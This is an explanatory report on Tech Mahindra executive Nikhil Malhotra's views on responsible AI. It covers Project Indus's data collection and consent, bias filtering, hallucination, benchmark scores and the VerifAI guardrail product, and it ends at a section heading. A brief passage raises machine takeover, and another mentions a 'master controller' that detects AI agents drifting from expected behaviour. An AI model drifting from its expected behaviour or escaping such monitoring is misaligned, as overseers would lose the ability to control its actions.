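# Nikhil Malhotra on responsible AI and guardrails in business use

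## Who is Nikhil Malhotra, and what does Malhotra mean by responsible AI?

Nikhil Malhotra is Chief AI and Innovation Officer at Tech Mahindra, an Indian company that builds and runs IT systems for other businesses. The company reports having more than 149,000 staff in over 90 countries and more than 1,100 clients. Malhotra leads Project Indus, Tech Mahindra's language model for Hindi and its dialects, and often speaks publicly about how businesses should use AI.

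Malhotra started at IBM in 2006 and moved to Tech Mahindra in 2007, according to a June 2020 interview with IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal. In 2014 the chief executive asked him to start a research division, which became Makers Lab. The lab began with standard machine-learning methods. By 2020 his team was also working on quantum computing, which he called one of the company's biggest bets, and studying the brain in the hope of finding algorithms that need less data. The World Economic Forum lists him as an AI Fellow working on responsible AI and quantum ethics.

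Malhotra's current title, listed on Tech Mahindra's author profile, *Nikhil Malhotra*, covers AI and innovation, so he speaks for both the growth of the company's AI work and the limits on it.

### Four terms

Most of what Malhotra says about responsible use concerns large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text by predicting it, having been trained on large amounts of text. Suppose a bank uses an LLM to answer questions in the chat window on its website, and a farmer asks about a tractor loan. If the model quotes an interest rate the bank has never offered, that is a hallucination, meaning plausible output that is false or unsupported. If it tends to suggest smaller loans to women than to men with the same income, that is bias, meaning a systematic tendency to treat or portray groups of people unfairly.

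A guardrail is a check that can block, alter or flag what goes into or comes out of a deployed model. The bank could compare every rate in a reply with its published list and hold back any reply that does not match. This would catch the invented rate but not the smaller loans, because each of those replies may look reasonable by itself and the unfairness shows only across many of them.

### Project Indus, 2023 to 2026

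Project Indus began with a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. At an event in India in June 2023, Rajan Anandan, a former Google vice-president, asked him how an Indian team might build a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models" and that it was Indians' job to try anyway. CP Gurnani, then chief executive of Tech Mahindra, posted the answer on Twitter with the words "CHALLENGE ACCEPTED" (NDTV, 2023). Altman objected that the question had been about competing with OpenAI with $10 million, and said a better question was what a startup could do that nobody had done before.

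Malhotra was then working on BHAML (Bharat Markup Language), a system that let children write computer code in a language of their choice. He took on Project Indus the same month. In early 2024 he described its first test version to Analytics India Magazine. The model had 539 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A team of 14 trained it on about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which took four or five days on about 48 graphics processors belonging to C-DAC, a state computing centre. Malhotra stressed that it was not an adaptation of Llama, the Meta model on which many Indian developers had built theirs.

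Tech Mahindra first tested this version on its own staff. On its project page, *The Indus Project*, the company promised an open-source release in February 2024, followed by a chat version and then voice. It launched the model four months late, on 28 June 2024, and Rediff's *Tech Mahindra Launches Indic Language LLM 'Project Indus'* carried the company's description of it as a model for Hindi and "37+ dialects". An early version of the model card (the document published with a model that states its training data, uses, limits and test results) lists only four languages: Hindi, Bhojpuri, Maithili and Dogri (Malhotra, Brahme and colleagues, *Model Card for Indus*).

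The released model had about 1.2 billion parameters. Intel's customer story *Tech Mahindra Bridges India's Language Gap with AI* reports that Makers Lab kept it small so that small firms and individuals could run it without GPUs, and that the lab had spent $400,000 on it in total. Malhotra called the project "a beacon to the world", proof that an IT services company could build an LLM from the ground up. The budget was impressively small, a twenty-fifth of the $10 million that Altman thought hopeless, but the project hardly refutes him, because a Hindi model of this size was never a competitor to OpenAI's. It is closer to Altman's second suggestion, that Indian startups should make something new.

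Later versions relied more on NVIDIA, the American chipmaker. Tech Mahindra built Indus 2.0 with NeMo, NVIDIA's software for developing models, and planned to show it at a summit in Mumbai in October 2024, according to NVIDIA's *India Enterprises Serve Over a Billion Local Language Speakers Using LLMs*. Tech Mahindra says the Indian government chose it as one of 12 organisations to build the country's foundation models under the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme. This led to a model with 8 billion parameters for teaching physics and other school subjects in Hindi, which the company launched in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, as reported in Elets News Network's *Tech Mahindra Launches Hindi-First Education LLM at India AI Impact Summit 2026*.

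Tech Mahindra's *Hybrid AI Architectures for Multilingual Education*, which Malhotra wrote with two colleagues later in 2026, describes fine-tuning (further training) NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on 112,000 educational records, which took just under 13 hours. Nemotron has about 30 billion parameters but uses only some 3 billion at a time, so it needs less computing power to run. They found the model strong in science and mathematics but uneven in Indian languages. It did best in Hindi, and in languages with less training data it sometimes slipped into a neighbouring language or mixed scripts. Fine-tuning another company's model is sensible engineering, but it differs greatly from the 2024 claim, which emphasised building a model from scratch.

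### "AI Delivered Right"

Malhotra's fullest account of responsible use is *AI Delivered Right*, a 2025 essay on Tech Mahindra's website. He complains that companies have landed in "POC hell", where a proof of concept, or trial version, is far easier to set up than a system that works at full scale. His first rule is therefore that staff work out whether AI would bring the client a return on its investment before they use it. Tech Mahindra does not "whitewash AI into every use case just to adopt it", he writes.

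The slogan covers four aims. Productivity means better tools for individual developers and a close look at whole business processes, which staff break into smaller tasks before they apply AI. For Malhotra, transformation includes training, as well as advice to clients on which uses to choose. Innovation is the company's own research, most prominently Project Indus. The fourth aim, assurance, includes ethics. Malhotra defines it as the principles for measuring a company's AI activity, "which may include fairness, bias mitigation, transparency, and more", and he points to VerifAI, Tech Mahindra's product for testing and monitoring clients' data, models and AI agents.

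In Malhotra's account, responsible AI is largely good management. This approach has some merit, because a chatbot that nobody needs can still mislead customers, and a rule that weeds out pointless projects also removes their risks. But return on investment measures profit. A lender's screening model could pass that test while wrongly rejecting reliable borrowers from one district. Of the four aims, only assurance could catch this fault, and Malhotra does not say in the essay whether a bad assurance result can stop a project that does well on the other three, which may be the most important thing for a client to know.

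Sarkar and Malhotra (2022) wrote in *Supercomputers, AI and the metaverse*, an article for the World Economic Forum, that the use of AI must be transparent, explainable, bias-free and accountable. To meet this standard, they wrote, people must be able to explain why someone started a calculation and what happened when the AI ran it, make sure that no human prejudice went in at the start, and know who answers for the result. The 2025 essay has no such list and does not address who answers for mistakes. In an interview that year, Analytics Insight's *Building Sovereign Systems, Responsible AI Teams, & Leading IndiaAI’s Next Wave*, Malhotra did say that responsible AI needs frameworks that balance accountability with innovation.

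Sarkar and Malhotra also wrote in the 2022 article that the flaws of AI come directly from the data and are not caused by the algorithms, which looks too simple. Biased data does produce biased results, but developers also choose what a model should aim for, and that choice can do harm even when the data is accurate. For example, a speech system trained to make as few errors as possible on average will tend to do well on dialects with many speakers in the data and badly on the rest. Their explanation also doesn't fit hallucination very well, since a program built to produce likely text can produce falsehoods even when everything it learned from was true.

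In the 2020 interview, Malhotra treated ethics as a condition for adopting AI. He told IndiaAI that organisations lacked trust because many people did not want machines to take decisions, and that trust together with more ethical AI would bring the biggest economic effect in India. He also wants people to stay in charge of difficult work. In NDTV's *Will AI Replace Young Coders?*, he says that complex software still needs strong human supervision, and that junior programmers will move towards guiding and checking what AI writes.

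Most of the results he cites concern speed and data quality. He told Analytics Insight that automation had halved the time a software company took to resolve cases, and that a European telecoms client had improved the quality of its data pipelines by 70% while cutting development time by 20%. He named the assurance product but gave no figure for its results.

Malhotra is an executive at a company that sells remedies for the problems he describes, and it can sell more of this work when clients worry more about bias and hallucination. Tech Mahindra's *AI Delivered Right*, a services page headed by the same slogan, offers "Assurance Delivered" and prints the opening of Malhotra's essay as the leader's perspective. In July 2026, the company's chairman, Anand Mahindra, responded to some investors' fears that AI would kill Indian IT services by telling shareholders that businesses would need "trusted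 partners to deploy AI securely and effectively", as quoted in Prokerala's *AI will transform, not diminish, India's IT services industry* (2026).

Malhotra's advice could still be right. Telling clients to leave AI out where it brings no return costs the company some sales, although it can charge for the evaluation. His statements are good evidence of what he recommends, but much weaker evidence that the products do what he says. The same caution applies to the Intel and NVIDIA pages, since both companies supply the project and use it to advertise.

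### Self-reliance

In February 2026 Malhotra defined self-reliance in AI as owning the infrastructure and controlling the algorithms. This is close to what governments and companies call sovereign AI, meaning AI whose infrastructure, data and models a country controls itself. Malhotra sees it partly as a matter of bias. He told Intel that each country has its own cultural biases and "doesn't want another country's biases projected into their AI conversations".

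The worry is reasonable for Hindi speakers, whose dialects he says the global companies do not cover. But ownership only determines who can correct a model, and a model that Indians build and run can still treat women or speakers of a small dialect unfairly.

It is also unclear how much control the definition requires. Tech Mahindra's Indonesian model, Sahabat-AI, is a fine-tuned Llama, and the latest Indus work starts from NVIDIA's Nemotron. A company can run an open model on its own machines and change it, but it did not choose the original training data. Malhotra seems to accept this, since in the Analytics Insight interview he treated both building a model from the ground up and customising a global one as routes to sovereign AI. Only the first would qualify under the stricter reading of "controlling the algorithms".

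### Longer-term risk

Malhotra has said little about whether advanced AI could escape human control. In the last lines of the 2025 essay, he asks, "Will humans prevail, or will machines take over?" He calls this a quintessential question, but answers only that AI can serve businesses and humanity if people harness its power responsibly. He does not describe how machines might take over or say how likely he thinks it is. A few lines earlier, he is firmer about a different long-term problem. He says that AI's growing demand for energy and computing power makes its present path unsustainable, and that Makers Lab is looking for new kinds of model.

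His other statements add little beyond tone. Jennifer Schenker, in *Interview Of The Week*, a pandemic-era feature for the technology publication The Innovator, quotes him as saying that human consciousness evolved the machines and the machines are now evolving ours, and that "we are looking towards a balance between humankind and machines". A 2024 speaker profile from Analytics India Magazine describes his admiration for the marvels that "man and machine" create together. In the 2022 article, Sarkar and Malhotra worried about prejudice carried over into virtual worlds, the privacy of people's thoughts, and the growing influence of supercomputers and the companies that make them, but they did not discuss loss of control. Malhotra lists artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most mental tasks, among the subjects on which Makers Lab works with governments and universities,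 but he did not discuss its dangers with Analytics Insight.

The closest he comes to describing a safeguard is a sentence in the essay about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. He writes that if agents drift from their expected behaviour, a "master controller" in VerifAI detects and manages it. This describes a single client's software, and he does not say what would happen if the controller went wrong.

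## How did Project Indus gather its language data, and what did contributors consent to?

Hindi text is easy to find online, but its dialects are mainly spoken. Malhotra told Analytics India Magazine in 2023 that most of the available material on them was in YouTube videos and spoken samples. Project Indus therefore asked people to donate samples of their language, and Makers Lab added text from websites and books.

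### Recordings, books and web pages

In 2023, Tech Mahindra opened a website for bhasha daan, Hindi for "language donation". Visitors clicked "Make a Contribution", chose a dialect, listened to a sample of it and recorded a sentence without giving a name. CP Gurnani advertised the site on X. *Reviving India's linguistic heritage through Advanced AI*, an August 2023 article in the magazine of the parent group, Mahindra, invited readers to send a short phrase in their dialect or in ordinary Hindi, and to ask family and friends to do the same. In February 2025, Intel put the number of online samples at 150,000.

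Malhotra told Analytics India Magazine in early 2024 that he had also sent teams to Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan and parts of Bihar, where they met professors and used the same portal. The non-profit Tech Mahindra Foundation helped collect dialect samples. Tech Mahindra asked its staff for everyday sentences such as "Main ghar se bahar jata hoon" ("I go out of the house"). Field workers gathered old books for Maithili, Bhojpuri, Magahi and Braj Bhasha, and the team digitised them.

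These methods alone would have taken years, so the team turned to sources with far more text. Makers Lab's model card, *Indus-1.1B-IT*, lists articles scraped from Hindi news sites, including Amar Ujala, Jagran and Patrika. It also lists Wikipedia, Common Crawl (a free archive of web pages) and the prime minister's radio talks. The team translated part of the Pile, a large English dataset for training AI, into Hindi. It tried three translation models and judged IndicTrans2, from the Indian research group AI4Bharat, the best.

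The reported totals differ. A press summary on Tech Mahindra's project page mentions 1.2 terabytes of data. For the 2024 release, the card lists over 500 gigabytes of raw data, or about 200 gigabytes after cleaning. It also lists 22 billion tokens, up from 10 billion in the test version. The card does not explain why its raw total is less than half the earlier figure.

Volunteers probably contributed a tiny share of this data. If each of the 150,000 online samples held 20 tokens, they would total 3 million, or about one token in 7,000. The samples may have mattered more than their share suggests, because they contained dialect, which other models lacked. But the model card does not list the recordings among its sources, and someone would have had to transcribe them first, since the model learns from text. Intel reports that the samples helped to train the model but does not explain how.

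### What the volunteers agreed to

Malhotra's main assurance about consent is that the site took no personal information. This may be true of names and phone numbers, but a voice can identify its speaker. *INDICVOICES* (Javed, Nawale and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a large collection of Indian speech, points out that such recordings can also be used to identify speakers and verify their identity. To put a name to an anonymous recording, someone would need another recording of the same person. The search is easier when a dialect has few speakers, and Malhotra wants to serve languages with as few as 100,000.

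Mahindra told volunteers in the invitation that their phrase would help to train an AI system, and presented the project as a chance to raise the profile of both Tech Mahindra and India. It is unclear what else they knew, because searches find neither the portal, ProjectIndus.in, nor its terms of use. Terms may have existed, but without seeing them, nobody outside the company can tell whether volunteers agreed to have their recordings published, used commercially or stored permanently.

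Commercial use was part of the plan. Malhotra described an enterprise version alongside the open one, and he told Intel that Mahindra Finance, the group's lending arm, was already using Indus to automate tasks. Intel's summary, however, describes this as a possibility. Tech Mahindra's *Privacy Policy* (2026) offers rights to delete data and withdraw consent, but it is written for website visitors and job applicants and does not mention donated recordings.

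The Indian government's language programme, Bhashini, runs a similar donation site whose terms are public. Under Bhashini's *Terms of Use* (2021), contributors must be over 18 or have a parent's consent. They agree that anyone may use their recordings without restriction. They can ask for deletion by email, but according to the terms, staff cannot delete data they cannot link to the person asking.

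A donor to Project Indus would face the same problem, because she gave no name and would find it hard to prove which recording was hers. The project could have solved much of this by giving donors a random receipt number after each recording, without identifying anyone. Even then, deleting a recording would not remove what a trained model had learned from it, and the company could not recall copies of the model that people had downloaded.

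Still, anonymity protects donors, because a thief who stole the recordings would get sentences with no names attached. For someone who donated one harmless sentence about leaving the house, this protection probably matters more than an easy way to withdraw. Makers Lab also removed mobile numbers from its text and released the model openly, so the people who helped can use the result and benefit more than they would from a closed product.

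None of this addresses the concern that field teams met in the villages. Malhotra told Intel that village elders were hard to convince because "they were concerned about giving away their language". He did not describe what the teams told the elders or whether any refused. Their concern goes beyond privacy. A dialect belongs to all its speakers, so one villager cannot consent for the rest, but a company can collect the dialect with the agreement of only some of them.

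Malhotra says the project's first principle was to preserve endangered dialects by including them in the model. This could be a large benefit, but it doesn't settle who should profit. BMZ Digital's *Building an Open and Responsible Voice Technology Ecosystem* (2026), a policy report on Indian languages, treats value-sharing and consent as separate issues.

### Scraped text

People whose writing was scraped had no "Make a Contribution" button to click. Wikipedia's writers agree to reuse when they publish there, but a reporter at Patrika, or someone whose old blog ended up in Common Crawl, made no comparable choice about Project Indus. The model card describes the scraping scripts but does not mention permission from publishers. In 2023 Malhotra described some of this material as "commonly available on the internet", which explains how the team could get it but does not show that the writers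 consented.

The people described in the articles had even less say. Removing phone numbers helps them only a little, since a name and a village can identify someone just as well. The card also mentions removing biased text, but this protects readers of the model's output more than the people in its data.

Malhotra's account of willing donors describes only a small fraction of the data, and clients who hear it should not assume that it covers the rest. Scraping is the usual way to build an LLM, and 3 million donated tokens were too few to train this one, so it would be unfair to single out Project Indus for scraping.

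### What Indian law requires

Taxmann's *Lawful Processing and Consent under DPDP Act 2023* (2026) explains that India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 (DPDP Act) requires consent to be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and given through a clear action. Consent covers only the data needed for the stated purpose. The company must provide a notice before or with its request, make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it, and prove that it had consent if someone challenges this in a proceeding.

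Pressing a record button after reading what the recording is for would probably count as a clear action. Withdrawal and proof of consent are harder for an anonymous portal. A prior question is whether a short recording without a name counts as personal data at all, which may depend on how easily someone could recognise the speaker.

*The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (Ministry of Law and Justice, 2023) exempts personal data that people have themselves made public, as well as data that someone had a legal duty to publish. Its example is a person who blogs about her views. The exemption would cover many of the blog posts scraped into Common Crawl. It fits news articles less well, because a farmer named in a newspaper story about unpaid loans did not publish that information himself. The exemption concerns only privacy, so it does not settle whether a publisher's copyright allows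 the copying.

As of December 2026, neither the consent standard nor this exemption is in force. The Act takes effect in stages, according to ICAI's annotated copy, *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023). The definitions and several administrative sections took effect on 13 November 2025, and the registration of consent managers followed a year later. Consent managers are licensed services that will let people give, track and withdraw consent for many companies in one place. Singh, Inuganti and Sahay (2026) confirm in *The practicalities of implementing India’s Digital Personal Data Protection Act* that the main duties start on 13 May 2027.

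Tech Mahindra ran its collection drive years before these duties begin, so the portal did not breach them. The new Data Protection Board, which will hear such cases, could not have ruled on it either. Rijo (2026), in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, reported in mid-November that the government had still not announced any board members.

The old recordings could still cause difficulty after May 2027. According to TaxGuru, the Act also calls for notices to people who consented before it began. If the recordings count as personal data and the company still uses them, it will have to notify donors whose names it never collected, and a public announcement may be the best it can do.

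### Signed forms and paid work

The IndicVoices project used a fuller consent procedure. Javed and colleagues gathered 7,348 hours of speech in 22 languages from 16,237 people. Local organisers first told people what the data was for and what they would earn. A coordinator then met each participant, explained the task, its purpose, its length and, again, the pay, and asked them to sign a consent form. The coordinator also recorded the person's name, phone number, age and occupation. Such records make consent much easier to prove, and probably to withdraw, but they also create the list of names that Project Indus avoided.

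Karya, an Indian non-profit whose app IndicVoices used, addresses more directly who profits from the data. TIME reported in July 2023 that Karya paid at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, and gave contributors all the revenue whenever it resold their data. The royalties were modest, with $116,000 shared among about 4,000 people, or about $29 each, and none of Karya's 30,000 workers had reached its $1,500 limit on earnings. Paid contributors may still not understand what their data is for. Many of the villagers TIME met knew little about AI, and Karya found it worked best to tell them they were teaching the computer to speak Kannada, their language.

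Project Indus could probably have afforded to pay its donors. If each of the 150,000 online samples took one minute, Karya's minimum rate would have come to $12,500, about 3% of the project's $400,000 budget. Processing the payments would have added to the cost, and donors would have had to give up some anonymity to receive them. Many might have preferred anonymity to a few cents a sentence, but the project could have let them choose. An offer to share later income with the villages might also have partly reassured the elders.

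### Synthetic text in the 2026 model

For the education model it launched in February 2026, Tech Mahindra filled gaps in its data with synthetic text, meaning text that software produces. Lokmat Times' *Tech Mahindra, NVIDIA partner to launch education-focused AI model under Project Indus* (2026) reports that the team used NVIDIA's NeMo Data Designer to generate half a billion synthetic tokens because data in some languages was scarce. That is more than 160 times the 3 million tokens that the online samples may have held.

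Synthetic sentences are better for privacy than recordings in one respect, because they contain nobody's voice and have no speaker to ask for consent. But software that writes Hindi has learned from Hindi that people wrote, which raises the question of whether those writers consented, and they are harder to trace than recorded speakers.

The change could matter most for small dialects. Software cannot produce good sentences in a dialect it has little data on, so developers still need speakers at the start, and those speakers can refuse. Once a model has learned enough, its owner can generate new sentences without returning to the village, and the elders' refusal would no longer make much difference.

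## How does Malhotra's team test for bias and deal with hallucination?

Makers Lab tried to remove bias from Project Indus by filtering its training text. It reported no test of the bias that remained. It warned users about hallucination and left most of the checking to the businesses that deploy the model.

### The bias filter

In 2023, Malhotra told Analytics India Magazine that the team would use both people and automatic techniques to keep racial, ethnic and gender bias out of the data. By early 2024 the team had built a tool for this, which he described to the magazine. People labelled 70,000 to 80,000 sentences for bias, and the team used the labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to recognise nine types of bias. Makers Lab reports that its "Bias Removal Toolkit", presumably the same tool, detected and removed biased language in the training text.

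Malhotra did not name the nine types. *HiBias*, a 2026 dataset of 300 Hindi news articles, also uses nine types, but it comes from separate research on media bias. Its annotators had to give a reason for each label, which makes disputed cases easier to check.

To take an invented example, suppose people have labelled "Auratein paisa nahin sambhaal saktin" ("Women cannot manage money") as biased, and the classifier learns to flag sentences like it. It would rightly remove a blog post that repeats the claim. But it might also remove "Log kehte hain ki auratein paisa nahin sambhaal saktin, par yeh galat hai" ("People say that women cannot manage money, but this is wrong"), because most of the words are the same. The model would then lose a sentence that argues against the prejudice.

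The filter would also miss bias that appears only across many sentences. Hindi verbs often show gender, so "doctor aaya" usually means that a male doctor came, and "doctor aayi" that a female doctor did. Neither sentence is biased by itself, but if the first is far more common in the training text, the model will tend to write about doctors as men.

The test version of Indus was trained on 10 billion tokens, or about 500 million sentences if each had 20 tokens. A classifier that wrongly flagged even 1% of them would delete 5 million harmless sentences. The loss would hurt most in the dialects, which had little text to begin with. The model card gives no error rate for the classifier, and Malhotra did not say who labelled the sentences or whether any were in dialect.

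Good examples of bias are also hard to find. *Akal Badi ya Bias* (2024), a study of gender bias in Hindi, reports that existing methods struggled to pick out biased sentences, so the researchers collected some through field studies with rural and low-income women. Makers Lab already had teams in the villages who could have asked residents which sentences they found insulting.

The filter was probably still worth building, since a model trained on fewer insults should repeat fewer of them. But filtering only changes the training data, so someone still has to test the model's answers for bias.

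### Testing the answers

The model card contains no bias score. In it, Makers Lab warns that the model's output may include "disturbing and harmful stereotypes" and calls any such stereotypes "purely un-intentional and coincidental". "Unintentional" is fair, but "coincidental" is wrong, because a model picks up stereotypes from patterns in its data. The warning probably did not come from a test, since it was already in an early version of the card, Hugging Face's *ProjectIndus*, when most of the other fields were blank.

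*FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) shows what a bias test for India could look like. Its benchmark, INDIC-BIAS, covers 85 identity groups: 30 regional groups, 24 castes, 19 tribes and 12 religions. Annotators from different communities listed stereotypes they knew from experience, and five sociologists refined the list. The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help write 20,000 scenario templates with blanks for the groups' names, and people checked the results.

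In one template, a man picks a tourist's pocket in a market. The model receives two versions, one with a Hindu man and one with a Muslim man, and is asked which is more plausible. Since nothing in the story favours either, it should refuse to choose. In other tasks, the model assigns blame or praise in an ambiguous story, or gives advice to members of different groups.

The researchers tested 14 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Gemini. On average, the models favoured Brahmins and other higher castes and were biased against Dalits, the castes once called untouchable, and against regional groups such as Biharis. In the plausibility stories about crime, they chose Dalits nearly 70% of the time and Brahmins less than 35%. Across all tasks, they matched groups with the expected stereotypes in over half of cases, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random between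 the two groups and a refusal. Asking the models to reason first did not reliably help, but offering "none of the above" as an answer made them refuse more often.

The benchmark leaves out gender and combinations such as caste and religion, and newer models may do better. It appeared a year after the release of Indus, so Makers Lab could not have used it in 2024. But the lab could have run a much simpler test by asking Indus for loan advice for a Dalit farmer and then for a Brahmin farmer with the same income, and comparing the answers over a few hundred such pairs.

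### Another country's biases

These results complicate Malhotra's argument to Intel that countries do not want another country's biases in their AI. No Indian company made any of the 14 models, yet they reproduced Indian prejudices about caste and region, probably learned from text about India, much of it by Indians. A Dalit borrower has no reason to prefer these prejudices to foreign ones. Building a model in India would not keep the Indian prejudices out, because the Hindi newspapers and web pages used to train it would contain plenty of similar text.

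Indus may have foreign biases as well. Part of its training text was an English dataset that the team translated into Hindi, and translation leaves most stereotypes intact.

Malhotra's argument is stronger as a claim about who will notice bias. Nawale and colleagues point out that most fairness research focuses on the West, and a developer in California may never think to test for bias against Biharis. An Indian team is more likely to think of it, which is an advantage if the team runs the tests. Malhotra's examples in 2023 were race, ethnicity and gender. He did not mention caste or religion, although the nine types may include them.

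### Warnings about hallucination

Makers Lab attributes hallucination in Indus to "single instruction tuning". Instruction tuning is further training on requests paired with good answers, which teaches a model to answer a question instead of continuing the text. The lab seems to mean that it did this only once. More tuning might have helped, but the lack of it probably doesn't fully explain the hallucination, because a model with 1.2 billion parameters can store relatively few facts. Elsewhere in the model card, the lab gives a broader reason, that generative models tend to hallucinate.

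Hallucination was a serious problem for Indus. Intel (2024) published a white paper, written mostly by Tech Mahindra architects, on how fast Indus ran on Intel's processors. It did not measure accuracy, but it printed the model's answers to nine questions. For a question about who Jesus was, Indus generated an answer in which he was born in Persia, spent 12 years in jail and lived for about 15,000 years. Its output also named the emperors Ashoka and Akbar as founders of dynasties that their grandfathers had founded, though it correctly gave the Buddha's birthplace as Lumbini. Nine answers are too few to give an error rate, but the questions were basic, and several were about Indian history, where a Hindi model should do best.

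The card advises caution wherever factual accuracy matters and rules out "high-stakes decision-making tasks such as medical diagnosis or legal advice". It tells developers to fine-tune the model on good data for their own purpose and to keep testing it. These instructions are sensible, and the lab deserves credit for publishing them. But they leave most of the work to the small firms and individuals for whom the lab kept the model small, and those users are the least able to do it.

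The warnings also fit awkwardly with the uses the lab lists, which include healthcare as well as call centres, the car industry and telecoms. Even if a healthcare chatbot is meant only to book appointments, patients will ask it about their symptoms, and someone has to make sure that it doesn't answer. The lab planned to train the model further on ratings of its answers before businesses used it in these industries, but the card gives no results from this step.

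Malhotra described riskier uses to Intel in 2025, saying that farmers could ask their phones which pesticides to use, on which crop and when. The card does not specifically exclude such advice, but a wrong answer could ruin a harvest or poison someone.

Mahindra Finance is the most concrete case. It is unclear whether the lender was already using Indus, as Malhotra told Intel, or only considering it, as Intel's summary suggests. Both could be true if staff used it for office work first, but Malhotra also said that customers could speak in their dialect and solve their problems much faster. He gives no error rate and describes no checks. If customers were already relying on the model, one wrong answer about a repayment date could mean a late fee for a poor family.

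### The 2024 scores

The scores that Makers Lab published for the 2024 release are mostly no better than guessing.

| Test | Language | Indus | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | Hindi | 21.7% (24.7% normalised) | about 25% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | Hindi | 36.2% (35.5% normalised) | about 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | English | 22.7% (normalised) | about 25% |
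| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | English | 25.0% (normalised) | 25% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | English | 23.1% | 25% |
| Winogrande (working out what a word refers to) | English | 49.6% | 50% |

All six tests are multiple-choice. The normalised scores correct for answer length, since a model tends to give longer answers a lower probability. Only the ARC-Easy score is clearly above chance, by about 11 percentage points, which suggests that Indus had learned some simple science in Hindi. The English results are of little use for judging a model built for Hindi.

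In *Project Indus*, an abstract on the company's website, Malhotra and three colleagues claim "top benchmarking results", but the published scores do not support this. Malhotra also told Intel that the model "performed well" on ARC and HellaSwag. He may have meant a later version of the model, since he said the team sent Intel each change for testing, or a Hindi version of HellaSwag. Nobody outside the company can check either possibility without those scores.

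His claim that the model is competitive is better supported. In a set of comparison scores on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gets 22.6% on ARC in Hindi, or 26.1% normalised. The two tests may have differed in detail, but a chance-level score seems to have been normal for a model this small. Indus is therefore a respectable effort for its budget, though not a reliable source of facts.

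The metadata behind the card gives Indus a zero on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to common falsehoods, but the model probably did better than that. The score is the share of probability that a model puts on the true answers, so a real zero would mean Indus put practically none on them in any question. Even a model that knew nothing would score higher. The zero likely comes from the leaderboard's code, which Clémentine's *Fix TruthfulQA NaN scores to 0* changed to record missing TruthfulQA results as zeros.

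The metadata also has a zero for GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems in English. This zero could be genuine, because the model has to work out each answer and cannot guess from a list. The reported average of 20.07 includes both zeros, but the table on the card omits them, and the four scores it shows average about 30. The TruthfulQA zero is not evidence that Indus was unusually untruthful, but it leaves the card without a usable measure of truthfulness.

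### School subjects in 2026

Malhotra's team also evaluated NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning for teaching in 2026. Tech Mahindra tested the model on physics, chemistry, mathematics and biology at several grade levels, following India's national school curriculum. The team checked whether answers were correct, followed the curriculum, stayed in the right language and script, and sounded like a teacher's.

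Training began with a pilot on 1,000 examples, which took 39 minutes and reached a token accuracy of 98.92%. The full run, on 112,000 records, reached 87.61%. Token accuracy is the share of tokens a model predicts correctly when given the correct preceding text. It differs from the share of questions answered correctly, because a model could predict every word in a sentence about the boiling point of water and still get the number wrong. The pilot probably scored higher because a model can easily memorise 1,000 examples in three passes.

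Tech Mahindra reports that fine-tuning improved calculations and step-by-step solutions, and that factual accuracy rose in Dogri and Kashmiri. It gives no score for any language or subject, no hallucination rate and no bias results, so a school in Kashmir could not tell how often the model would give its pupils wrong answers.

The company's main remaining problem is answers that slip into a neighbouring language or mix scripts, which it treats as separate from factual accuracy. Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues (2025) count an answer in the wrong language as a type of hallucination in *BHRAM-IL*. Their benchmark has 36,047 questions in Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi, Odia and English, and they tested 14 models on 10,265 of them. The average score was 0.23 out of 1. It rose to 0.385 when they allowed small differences in wording and accepted right answers in the wrong language. The best model, OpenAI's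 GPT-OSS 120B, scored 0.44, or 0.61 on the more lenient measure.

The models did best in English, with Hindi first among the Indian languages. They were also better in English at spotting questions that make no sense, such as who the prime minister of Gujarat is (Indian states have chief ministers). They scored 0.57 on these in English and about 0.38 in the Indian languages. A company that tests its chatbot only in English could therefore overestimate how well it will treat callers in Hindi.

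Of the two models built mainly for Indian languages, Krutrim-2 scored about 0.30 and Navarasa 2.0 only 0.07. But on questions about India, Krutrim-2 slightly beat the GPT-OSS and Gemma models that had outscored it on general knowledge. This is some support for Malhotra's view that India needs its own models.

These scores are not hallucination rates, because some of the tasks, such as putting jumbled words in order, have little to do with facts, and strict marking can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. Software translated most of the questions, and people reviewed only about a tenth of them. Terdalkar and colleagues did not test Indus or Nemotron, but they released the full dataset, so Tech Mahindra could run the Hindi questions on its own models and publish the results.

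## What guardrails and rules does Malhotra recommend for companies in India?

Malhotra recommends that companies check an AI system from the first look at its data until long after its release, and that they report a few numbers on how well they control it. He supports existing principles on regulation and borrows from foreign frameworks, but has said little about what Indian law should require.

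### VerifAI from data to release

Tech Mahindra launched VerifAI soon after Project Indus and describes it as working in three stages. Before development, the software checks the quality of the client's data. During development, it tests the model and its settings for security and accuracy. After release, it checks that the answers are consistent, explainable and in line with users' expectations, and adjusts the model.

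Suppose a lender is building an assistant for its customers. The lender might find from the data check that a fifth of its loan records have no repayment date, and from the model test that the assistant answers questions about those dates wrongly. Monitoring might show that accuracy fell in April, when the lender raised its fees without updating the model. This last problem is drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour that makes earlier tests unreliable. The lender could not have found it by testing before release, because the fees had not yet changed.

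Users' expectations are a weak standard for a lender, though, because a customer who hopes for a low fee will be happy with a wrong answer that quotes one.

Mohit Joshi, Tech Mahindra's chief executive, claims that VerifAI has more than 30 controls for bias, drift, toxicity and other problems. His claim appears in *Accelerating Enterprise Transformation with AI at Scale*, a promotional page by Microsoft, a Tech Mahindra partner. A buyer needs to know how many faults each control catches and how many false alarms it raises, but neither Joshi's statement nor the launch announcement gives these figures or cites an independent test.

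### Groups of agents

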